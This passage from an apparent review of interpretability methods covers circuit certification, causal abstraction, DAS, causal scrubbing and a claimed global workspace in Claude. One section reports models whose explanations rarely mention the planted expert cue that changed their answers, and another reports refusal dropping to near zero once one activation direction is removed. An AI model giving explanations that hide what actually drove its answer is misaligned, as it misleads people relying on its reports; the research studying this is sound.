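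This result doesn't show that almost all circuit claims are true, because the audit included only claims whose estimated success rate in the pilot was above the threshold and whose predicted cost was within budget. The three uncertified claims remain undecided, since the audit can certify a claim but can't refute one. Each certificate has its own 5 per cent error level, with no correction for the number of claims.

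Certificates avoid the common mistake of trying many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and accepting the claim if any of them exceeds the threshold. When claims about the GPT-2 models were false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted them 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted none of these claims in 3,600 audits.

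To show that no smaller circuit suffices, the researchers had to rule out every smaller set of heads. Testing each head in a model on its own took about a thousand interventions, and testing every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. They certified that recalling capitals requires exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but exactly three in the models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion. All three models answer at least 99.9 per cent of these questions correctly.

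He and colleagues also tested refusal in five models. The models refused between 65 and 91 per cent of harmful requests normally, and at most 1.4 per cent after one direction was removed from their activations. Between 120 and 200 trials per model were enough to certify this effect. They conclude that the refusals "depend on one direction", but they certified only that removing one direction has this effect, and removing other directions might have it too. They also counted any reply without a refusal phrase in its first 12 tokens as a non-refusal, which would include incoherent text.

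### Do explanations use the cause of the answer?

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether models can correctly report why they gave an answer, using questions where the cause was known. The models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Without the sentence, the models chose that option about 22 per cent of the time. Adding it raised the rate by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B (the last number in each name gives billions of parameters). When then asked to explain their choice, the models attributed it to the expert in only 1.8, 0.4 and 6.4 per cent of cases respectively.

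These transcripts refute the behavioural claim that the models in this setting usually name what changed their answers. They don't show whether the explanation uses the cue without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh looked for three kinds of internal evidence that it does. Each kind can also appear when which option the expert named has no effect, so each needed its own control.

| Kind of evidence | Favourable result | Control | Result of the control |
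|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: a few components carry the cue's effect on the explanation. | The top components had 2.4 times the effect of random ones. | Repeat the comparison on other questions, with a required ratio of 2.0. | The ratio was 1.85, and the effect was too small relative to its spread. |
| Transport: activations from the answer, inserted into the explanation run, change the explanation. | The model's output moved by 0.194. | Insert activations from a run in which the expert named another option. | It moved by 0.189, almost the same amount. |
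| Recoverability: a direction in the activations predicts which option the expert named. | The direction accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variance on held-out questions. | Fit a direction in the same way with scrambled option labels. | In the model with the largest effect, the scrambled direction had 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. |

Eftekharizadeh abandoned the attribution and transport tests during development and ran only the recoverability test on the final test questions. To find the direction, they recorded the model's activations on each question with the expert naming one wrong option and then another, and fitted the direction to the change in activations. They then edited the component along this direction at the position where the model gives its answer, either erasing it or replacing it with its value when the expert names the other option. A score of 1 means the edit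 shifts the probabilities of the explanation's first word as far as changing the expert's statement in the prompt does.

The largest effect occurred in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the direction scored 0.0028, or about 0.3 per cent of the full shift. This was clearly above both zero and the effect of a random direction with the same statistics as the activations. The scrambled direction, which came from the same questions, layer and fitting procedure, reproduced most of the effect with edits of about the same size. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that a control reproduce less than half of the effect. With only the random direction as a control, the result would have looked specific to the cue.

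The failed control refutes the narrow prediction that the true direction would have more than twice the effect of a scrambled one. It neither refutes nor establishes the broader claim that the explanation uses the cue, which doesn't require the cue to act through this direction at this layer and position. Another subspace, a non-linear code or untested components could carry the influence. Even in the tested direction, the scrambled version left 24 to 39 per cent of the effect unexplained.

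A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests. Replacing the component along the direction scored 0.00047 and beat both controls in every repetition. But the edits along the true direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled control and twelve times as large as those along the random control, so their size may explain the difference. The design also can't separate the effect of which option the expert named from the effect of whether the expert agreed with the answer, since changing one changed the other. Eftekharizadeh kept the pass on record because it met the criterion fixed beforehand, and reported both problems.

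The comparison between the two Llama models also shows that how well a cue can be recovered from a model reveals little about how much the model uses it. The expert's statement shifted the smaller model's answers by 30 percentage points, less than half the shift in the larger model, but the direction predicted the cue almost equally well in both.

### The claim of a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make the broader claim that Claude models have representations with a role similar to that of the shared workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a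 deliberate plan about where to shop with the control of breathing, which normally happens without conscious access. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the models can use these representations for report and reasoning, while a much larger amount of processing is automatic. They take no position on whether the models experience anything.

To find these representations, they use a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$ it computes

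$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

the average effect of a small change to the activation $h$ at position $t$ on the final layer at the same or any later position $t'$. The average covers a thousand texts. Combined with the model's output weights, this gives one direction for each token, along which a change most raises the token's score. The J-space component of an activation is the part that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce.

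The lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says, so it is unsurprising that they affect its reports. Gurnee and colleagues tested further predictions of the workspace claim, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Prediction | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reports depend on the J-space component of a concept more than on the rest. | Swap the sport the model is thinking of for another, using only one part of the concept's representation. | The new concept reached the top five answers in 59 per cent of trials with the J-space component and 5 per cent with the rest. |
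| The model can hold content there on instruction. | Ask it to think of citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. | "Orange" appeared in the lens but not in the copied text. |
| Unspoken steps of reasoning pass through it. | Swap "spider" for "ant" when asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. | The answer changed from 8 to 6, and swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 such questions. |
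| Many later processes can use the same content. | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, language and continent, and make similar swaps for other concepts. | 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 did at double strength. |
| Routine processing doesn't need it. | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works with a Spanish passage. | The model named a French author when asked for one in the passage's language, but continued the passage in Spanish. |
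| It occupies only some layers and has limited capacity. | Compare the directions across layers and count how many are active. | Coherent content began about 38 per cent of the way through the model, with about 25 active directions and under 10 per cent of the variance. |
| It has unusually broad connections. | Compare how its directions and others interact with the weights of later components. | J-space directions interacted with more of them. |

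The test on reports could easily have failed. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a concept's representation. The researchers scaled both parts to the same size, which removes the problem that affected Llama-3.2-1B. They also repeated the swap with the rest of the representation while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, and the remaining 5 per cent fell to zero. If the rest had worked equally well with these coordinates fixed, the result would have refuted the claim that reports depend on the J-space.

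The evidence that many processes can use the same content is weaker, since three in five swaps failed at normal strength. Most failures involved concepts, such as number words, that were barely present in the lens before the swap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may not find the right directions for them. Both are possible, but researchers would need independent evidence that the lens had missed a concept before blaming it for a failed swap. Otherwise they could explain away every failure, and no failed swap could count as evidence against the workspace.

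The prediction that automatic tasks don't need the J-space can be tested only if researchers decide which tasks are automatic before intervening. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, but then the prediction can't fail. When they suppressed the most active J-space directions, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, while sentiment classification was nearly unaffected. Performance on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, also fell sharply, although they list one-step factual recall among the automatic tasks.

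Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) wrote *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* at Anthropic's invitation. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the human brain, call the finding a landmark but see important differences between the brain and language models. In the brain, content enters the workspace abruptly, either fully or not at all, and loops between brain regions then keep it active. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, though its successive layers and the tokens it generates may partly replace them. After the commentary's first draft, Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment with blends of two country names. In early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model they settled sharply on one country.

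Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test based on conditioning experiments, in which people need conscious access to link two events separated by a gap. In Claude's version, the first word of a list determines the last, and the number of words in between varies. If the J-space plays a similar role to conscious access, suppressing it should impair Claude's prediction of the last word when there is a gap, but not when the two words are adjacent. Preliminary results fit this pattern. Equal impairment in both cases would have counted against the comparison with human access.

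The commentary also includes Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result does not show whether subjective experience is present or absent.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish three claims, each stronger than the one before:

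- **Privileged set:** some representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible use.
- **Privileged stream:** these representations also form a unified whole, for example because they share mechanisms.
- **Full workspace:** this stream also has the structure the theory describes, with specialised modules that all receive its contents.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set and suggestive evidence for a stream. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the rest of the model consists of such modules. Butlin and colleagues also worry that the lens may tend to select directions with large effects inside the model, so the broad connections could result from that selection rather than from a shared workspace. Comparing these directions with others that affect the output equally strongly would help to separate the two explanations.

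Evidence against a stream would not necessarily be evidence against a privileged set. For example, the representations used in arithmetic and in creative writing might become accessible through separate mechanisms and barely influence each other. They would then not form a single stream, but Gurnee and colleagues could still be right that both are available for report and reasoning. To test this, researchers would need to know how information enters the J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they cannot yet explain.

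## How can one test that an algorithm describes what the network does?

A network that adds 1, 2 and 3 could first compute 1 + 2 or 2 + 3. The two algorithms differ only in their intermediate results, so a researcher can tell them apart by changing an intermediate result inside the network and checking whether the answer changes as it would under one of the algorithms.

### Matching interventions on the algorithm and the network

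An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables match interventions on the network. Testing for this takes four steps.

1. Write the algorithm as variables. To add the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, the first algorithm computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$.
2. State the alignment map, the function that says which part of the activations stands for which variable. Here the claim might be that a certain group of neurons, the site, holds $S$.
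3. Choose a base input and a source input, and intervene on both systems. Run the algorithm on the base input, but set $S$ to its value on the source input. Run the network on the base input, but replace the activations at the site with those from the source input.
4. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

With the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 1, 7), $S$ becomes 4 + 1 = 5, and the algorithm outputs 5 + 3 = 8. If the site instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the intervention inserts 1 + 7 = 8, and the network adds the first number of the base input and outputs 9. The table gives the predictions of these two accounts and three others, all for the base input (1, 2, 3).

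| What the site holds | Source (4, 1, 7) | Source (4, 1, 9) | Source (0, 3, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum of the first two numbers | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| sum of the last two numbers | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| the first number | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| sum of all three numbers | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Any output other than 8 for the first source refutes the claim that the site holds $a + b$. An output of 9 is consistent with two rival claims, which the second source would distinguish. The third source has the same $a + b$ as the base input, so it can't distinguish a site that holds this sum from one that does nothing.

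A failed prediction here doesn't refute the algorithm, because the network may compute $a + b$ and store it elsewhere. To show that the network doesn't use this algorithm at all, a researcher would have to rule out every alignment map of some agreed kind.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of cases in which the outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(x_i, x'_i) = A(x_i, x'_i)\big].$$

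$N(x, x')$ is the network's answer on base input $x$ with the site's activations taken from source input $x'$, and $A(x, x')$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching intervention. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

An algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of a network only if the two agree under every permitted intervention, including interventions on several variables at once, so one mismatch refutes the claim. Most researchers claim only that the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is high. That claim needs a baseline, because guessing gives about 50 per cent on a balanced yes-or-no task.

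### Learning where a variable is stored

The four steps assume that the researcher has already chosen a site to test. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, this was a clear limitation of the early work, because researchers who test the wrong sites can miss structure that is present.

In some networks the site is easy to find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-written network for a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and returns true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For the first pair, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. These values are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so comparing them recovers the variable "the objects in the first pair match".

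The variables in an algorithm rarely match separate sets of neurons in a trained network. When Atticus Geiger and others trained a network on this task, they could not find any set of neurons that matched the variables. They did find a match after using their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), to learn a rotation of the space of activations. Rotating the space means describing the same vector by its position along a new set of perpendicular directions.

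The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions $k$. DAS multiplies the activation vectors for the base and source inputs by a rotation matrix $R$, replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotates the result back. The rest of the network then runs as usual. Training adjusts $R$ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the IIA on pairs not used in training.

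A low IIA refutes a specific claim when the site is fixed, but when DAS learns the map, it may only mean that training did not find the right rotation or that the variable needs more than $k$ dimensions. A high IIA is also less surprising with DAS, because DAS trains the rotation to produce the predicted answers.

### Resampling what should not matter

Causal scrubbing tests whether the output stays the same when a hypothesis implies that it should. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed it in 2022, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, as a way to evaluate hypotheses about the information at every part of a model. In Redwood Research's online series *Causal Scrubbing*, they treat a hypothesis as a statement of which activations one can resample (replace with activations from other inputs) without affecting behaviour. They used causal scrubbing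 to study how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks whether parentheses are balanced.

If the site in the adding network holds only $a + b$, replacing its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (0, 3, 9) should still give the answer 6. A different answer refutes the claim. If the hypothesis gives a component no role, the replacement activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements together and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

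An interchange intervention can reject a hypothesis that includes a site with no effect, because the hypothesis predicts that the output will change. Scrubbing that site alone can't reject it, as the last column of the table shows. But an interchange at one site leaves the rest of the network intact, so it may not reveal that the hypothesis omits a component the network needs. Scrubbing also replaces that component's activation, so performance should fall.

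Causal scrubbing is also easier to pass with a vague hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that every activation depends on the entire input, the test can't resample anything, so it can't fail. A hypothesis that assigns a specific variable to each component allows many replacements, any of which might change the output.

### Comparing intermediate values directly

IIA compares only final answers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) criticises it for this and proposes a set of axioms for the steps in between. Each axiom allows a small error, written $\epsilon$. Three of them require the following.

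- If the network and the algorithm both run up to some step, the value decoded from the network's activations should match the algorithm's value.
- Each step should also match when tested separately, given the value that the network actually passed to it.
- If the algorithm replaces all the network's steps up to some point, the remaining layers should still give the network's original answer.

For the adding network, the first axiom requires a fixed rule that reads the sum of the first two numbers from the site, which is 3 for the input (1, 2, 3). The third axiom requires a rule that turns such a value back into an activation. The researcher computes 1 + 2 = 3 with the algorithm, turns this 3 into an activation, and lets the network finish the sum. In an interchange intervention, by contrast, the inserted activation comes from the network itself and may carry information besides the value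 3.

The first two axioms are separate because errors can accumulate. If an interpretation has ten steps and each is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on up to 10 per cent. Violating any axiom refutes the interpretation at the chosen tolerance. An interpretation that satisfies them all could still be wrong, because the paper presents the axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

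The axioms also require a rule for reading the variable's value from the swapped coordinates. DAS learns which coordinates to swap but doesn't provide this rule, so a researcher has to add it before checking the intermediate values.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, under these further assumptions:

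- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own, with at least one left over in each layer.

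The adding network shows why this works. An invertible map can recode the activations for (1, 2, 3) as the number $S = 3$ and a code for the entire input. For (4, 1, 7), it gives $S = 5$ and a different code. An interchange on $S$ combines $S = 5$ with the code for (1, 2, 3), which no real input produces. The map can therefore translate this combination into whatever activation makes the network output 8. Another map, built for the rival algorithm, can translate its own impossible combination into an activation that makes the network output 9. Because each map does the addition itself, both algorithms get an IIA of 100 per cent from the same network.

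The assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, randomly initialised transformers almost surely keep all the information about their inputs. The assumption about answers can fail because a language model's final layer may be unable to make some tokens the most likely, but this seems rare in practice.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map: maps that use the neurons as they are, rotations of the kind DAS learns, and non-linear maps built from invertible neural networks. On hierarchical equality, rotations reproduced the earlier finding that the variables are much harder to locate in the network's third layer than in its first. With the non-linear maps, this difference disappeared and IIA was near its maximum in every layer. IIA with these maps also exceeded 80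 per cent in a network with random weights.

One algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, had an IIA of around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps, since the information about the first object seems to be present. The theorem is therefore far from a practical method.

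They also studied sentences like the one about Mary and John, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm picked the answer using one variable, the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and aligned it perfectly with models that had random weights. The largest model began to get the answers right after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training.

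These experiments show that a high IIA is not enough to conclude that the network carries out the algorithm, at least when the map is flexible. A network with random weights has learned no procedure for picking out names, so the procedure must have come from the map. Experiments with sparse autoencoders on random networks showed a similar problem with description scores.

However, when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on others, the IIA was low. The map had apparently memorised how to treat particular names. The earlier tests did not reveal this because they used new sentences with the same names.

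### Limits on the map, and a reply from philosophy

One response is to allow only linear maps such as rotations, for which the theorem doesn't hold. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did, as one would hope if the map reflects what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument for linear maps. In some cases, though, even the linear map's IIA was higher than the network's accuracy, so a rotation may also partly learn the task.

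The restriction also assumes that networks store variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though Csordás and others found one in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear representations is strong. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as linear. Some models represent the days of the week on a circle, which Sutter and colleagues call non-linear and Geiger and colleagues call a linear feature with more than one dimension.

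Another response is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem and tried both scrambled controls and scores that penalise complex probes. Sutter and colleagues say that these researchers never settled on the right trade-off. For the same reason, an IIA score means little unless researchers also report how flexible the map was and how well it did on a random network.

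Geiger, Harding and Icard defend the broad definition of implementation. They accept that if any map is allowed, nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task, but they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

They illustrate this with a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes the answer in one step from all four objects. A separate unit records whether the first pair matches, but no other unit uses this information. That unit and the final answer together determine whether the second pair matches, so under a suitable map the circuit implements the algorithm that judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. But to "change the first judgement", a researcher has to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer. Many people would say that this circuit doesn't use the algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues attribute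 that intuition to how little the algorithm explains about the circuit.

They think a good explanation helps predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training. If a child solves the task for shapes and faces by judging each pair separately, the same procedure should work for shapes and arrows. If the child fails with arrows, the first test did not measure the general ability. They cite Huang and others (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and found that this helped predict whether the models would answer altered versions of a task correctly.

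This reply makes claims about algorithms refutable again, provided that researchers fix the map before they test it on a new kind of input. Such a test gave a clear result for the map that failed on unfamiliar names. The reply has less force for a claim about one fixed set of inputs. Geiger and colleagues concede that for a single, fully specified behaviour it is hard to ask for more than causal abstraction under some map, but the theorem makes the claim trivial in that case. They also leave open which maps to allow, and expect the answer to differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks.

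Geiger and colleagues add that an algorithm with a few mismatches can explain more than one that fits perfectly. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are the same, except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm with this exception built in would fit every case. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, with the exception treated as the network misrepresenting that pair. This is often reasonable, but researchers could excuse any failed prediction in the same way unless they set a limit on mismatches in advance.

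### The dispute over inactive pathways

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't remove every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that replacing part of an activation can produce the predicted answer by a route the network doesn't normally use. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units. Unit 1 equals $x$ but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is always 0 and has an output weight of 2. Unit 3 equals $x$ and has an output weight of 1. The output is therefore $2h_2 + h_3 = x$, where $h_i$ is the value of unit $i$.

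Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so that the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. The two inputs also differ along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally, but only because unit 1 differs. Replacing the base activation's component along this direction with the source's adds 2 to both units, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This intervention uses variation in unit 1, which does not affect the output, to activate unit 2, which is normally inactive.

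Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In one experiment they searched the hidden activations of the feed-forward network in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task. In another they searched the residual stream after that layer. The first column of results gives the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. Above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

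| What they replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| the whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| the learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| that direction without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| the learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing all the feed-forward activations slightly helped the right name, but replacing a single direction among them cut that name's advantage by almost half. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the output weights ignore. They concluded that this direction works like the one in the three-unit network. But they regard the direction in the residual stream as a success, because further experiments supported its role in the normal computation.

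Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that such directions reflect how a network's representations are arranged, and that a faithful representation need not avoid directions that later weights ignore. They also make three narrower objections.

Wu and colleagues tested unit 3 of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the right answer, by removing the part of its direction that the output ignores. The intervention then raised the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject unit 3. This happens only if the shortened direction isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1, as patching along a subspace requires, brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the result worse. But the misleading direction then gives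 5 as well. The network has only one output number, so removing the ignored part leaves the same direction in both cases, and the test can't separate the two with or without rescaling. The feed-forward layer in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test doesn't necessarily fail in this way there.

The second objection is that changing the direction in the feed-forward layer switched only 4.2 per cent of answers, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit measure can change a lot when little has happened. If an intervention lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure falls by about half, but the model gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with an effect of this size could together switch the answer. Both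 groups are right about their own measure. The result refutes the claim that this direction alone controls the answer, but not the claim that changing it shifts the model's preference.

The third objection concerns another experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to copy one answer, and that DAS should use many training examples and separate test examples. This is a strong objection to using that experiment as evidence about DAS in normal use.

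The two groups mostly agree about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, the direction in the residual stream had an IIA of 70 per cent and the one in the feed-forward layer had an IIA of 4 per cent. They too concluded that the feed-forward layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The groups disagree about how to describe a direction that can change the answer under intervention but has no visible role in a normal run.

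### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

In the last two rows of the table, replacing the learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole residual stream, even though the direction is only a part of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this is common. On the benchmark CausalGym, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of replacing the whole activation.

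They proved that if one splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of replacing the parts approximately add up to the effect of replacing the whole:

$$\text{effect of whole} \approx \text{effect of part} + \text{effect of rest}.$$

The approximation neglects terms that matter more when the two activations are far apart. It implies that a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the feed-forward layer of GPT-2, the whole had an effect of −8 per cent and the learned direction had an effect of 46.7 per cent, so the rest would have an effect of about −55 per cent by this rule. This fits an alternative description that Makelov and colleagues gave of their finding, in which a layer contains two subspaces whose effects normally cancel, and the intervention changes only one.

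Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to how DAS is trained. Its usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so training favours directions whose effect the rest of the activation would normally reduce. They tested this at the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. In one model with half a billion parameters, the usual objective produced a direction whose effect on the sentiment of film reviews was three times as large as that. When they changed only the objective, making its target the effect of replacing the whole input, the learned effects came close to that target across fourteen models. Inside the networks, the usual objective produced directions with larger effects than the whole activation at most sites, including some where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect.

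So a larger effect doesn't show that a learned direction has isolated a variable more cleanly, and researchers can check whether the effect exceeds that of replacing the whole activation at the same site. This doesn't settle which directions a network uses in a normal run. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction raises the output from 1 to 5, but replacing all three units does too, so there is no excess. The activation of unit 2 reveals the detour, because it is 2 after the intervention and 0 on every normal input.

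## What has been shown when several explanations pass the same test?

An interchange intervention can rule out many wrong algorithms and still leave more than one that passes. Nobody knows how many would pass for a language model, because there are far too many circuits and alignment maps to try. Researchers can try them all in a network with a handful of neurons.

### Every explanation of a small network

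In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be computed with several formulas, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" and "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". These two give the same outputs but have different intermediate values. When both inputs are true, "a or b" and "a and b" are both true, while "a and not b" and "b and not a" are both false. An explanation has to state which formula the network uses and which neurons compute its parts.

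The researchers searched for explanations in two ways, one starting from the network and the other from the algorithm. In the first, they ran every subnetwork on its own, kept those that made no errors, and looked for all the ways to read the neurons in each as logic gates. In the second, they took two formulas for XOR and tried every set of neurons that might hold each formula's intermediate values.

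| What they looked for | Test | How many passed |
|---|---|---|
| circuits | no errors when run alone | 85 |
| interpretations of a circuit | each neuron's activations fit its gate, given the gates before it | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| algorithms | IIA of 100 per cent | both formulas |
| places for an algorithm | IIA of 100 per cent | 159 for the two formulas together |

One neuron can be read as several different logic gates because a gate's output has only two values, while an activation can have many. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, so the activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "a or b" if 1 and 2 both count as true, and "a and b" if only 2 does. Both readings can pass the same test if other neurons supply whatever else the output needs.

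In networks trained on various logic gates, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, when the search started from circuits. It rose from 8 to 3,700 when the search started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one place where an algorithm fit.

These totals overstate the number of different mechanisms. A working circuit with one superfluous connection added counts as a separate circuit, and a task with only four possible inputs gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it levelled off after four gates. The problem remained in a larger network that they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 working circuits in its last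 layers, which were small enough to search. Each of these works in the full network if the earlier layers are kept intact, so the full network has at least that many.

Finding 85 perfect circuits refutes the claim that any one of them is the only circuit in this network that can compute XOR. If some perfect circuit leaves out a particular neuron, the finding also refutes the claim that the network needs that neuron. The claim that a given circuit is sufficient is still supported, since each of the 85 passed that test. The claim that a certain neuron computes "a or b" isn't refuted, but it isn't established as long as another interpretation fits equally well.

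Researchers who study language models often write as if there were one circuit to find. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), for example, defines the circuit for a task as "the minimal computational subgraph" that is faithful to the model's behaviour. The usual search methods would not reveal a second circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that they average each connection's importance over all the examples and return a single circuit, even if the model processes some examples differently.

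### The same behaviour in early and late layers

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what non-uniqueness would mean for an audit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If a provider files a circuit as evidence, a second competent analyst with the same model and software should reach a compatible conclusion. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about Mary and John by varying seven choices that analysts make:

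- the objective used to rank connections
- the kind of ablation
- the altered sentences that supply replacement activations
- the metric for judging a circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
- the variant of the prompt
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed", based on which layers dominate the circuit and how large it is. The probability that two analysts' statements differ is

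$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)},$$

where $N$ is the number of circuits and $n_c$ is the number that yield statement $c$. Before the main run, Mahale registered the prediction that $F$ would exceed 20 per cent.

Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", covered 41.1 per cent of the circuits, less than the 80 per cent required by even the loosest tolerance Mahale had registered. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", covered 28.5 per cent. Counting only the layers, 47.9 per cent of the circuits indicated early layers and 43.6 per cent late ones.

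Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10,000 connections may lie mostly in early layers and one of 10 mostly in late layers. Both descriptions can be correct, and they conflict only when an analyst presents each as the place where the model chooses the name. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers. This is the more informative figure. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed in 38.2 per cent of pairs, so the discovered circuits do carry information about the model.

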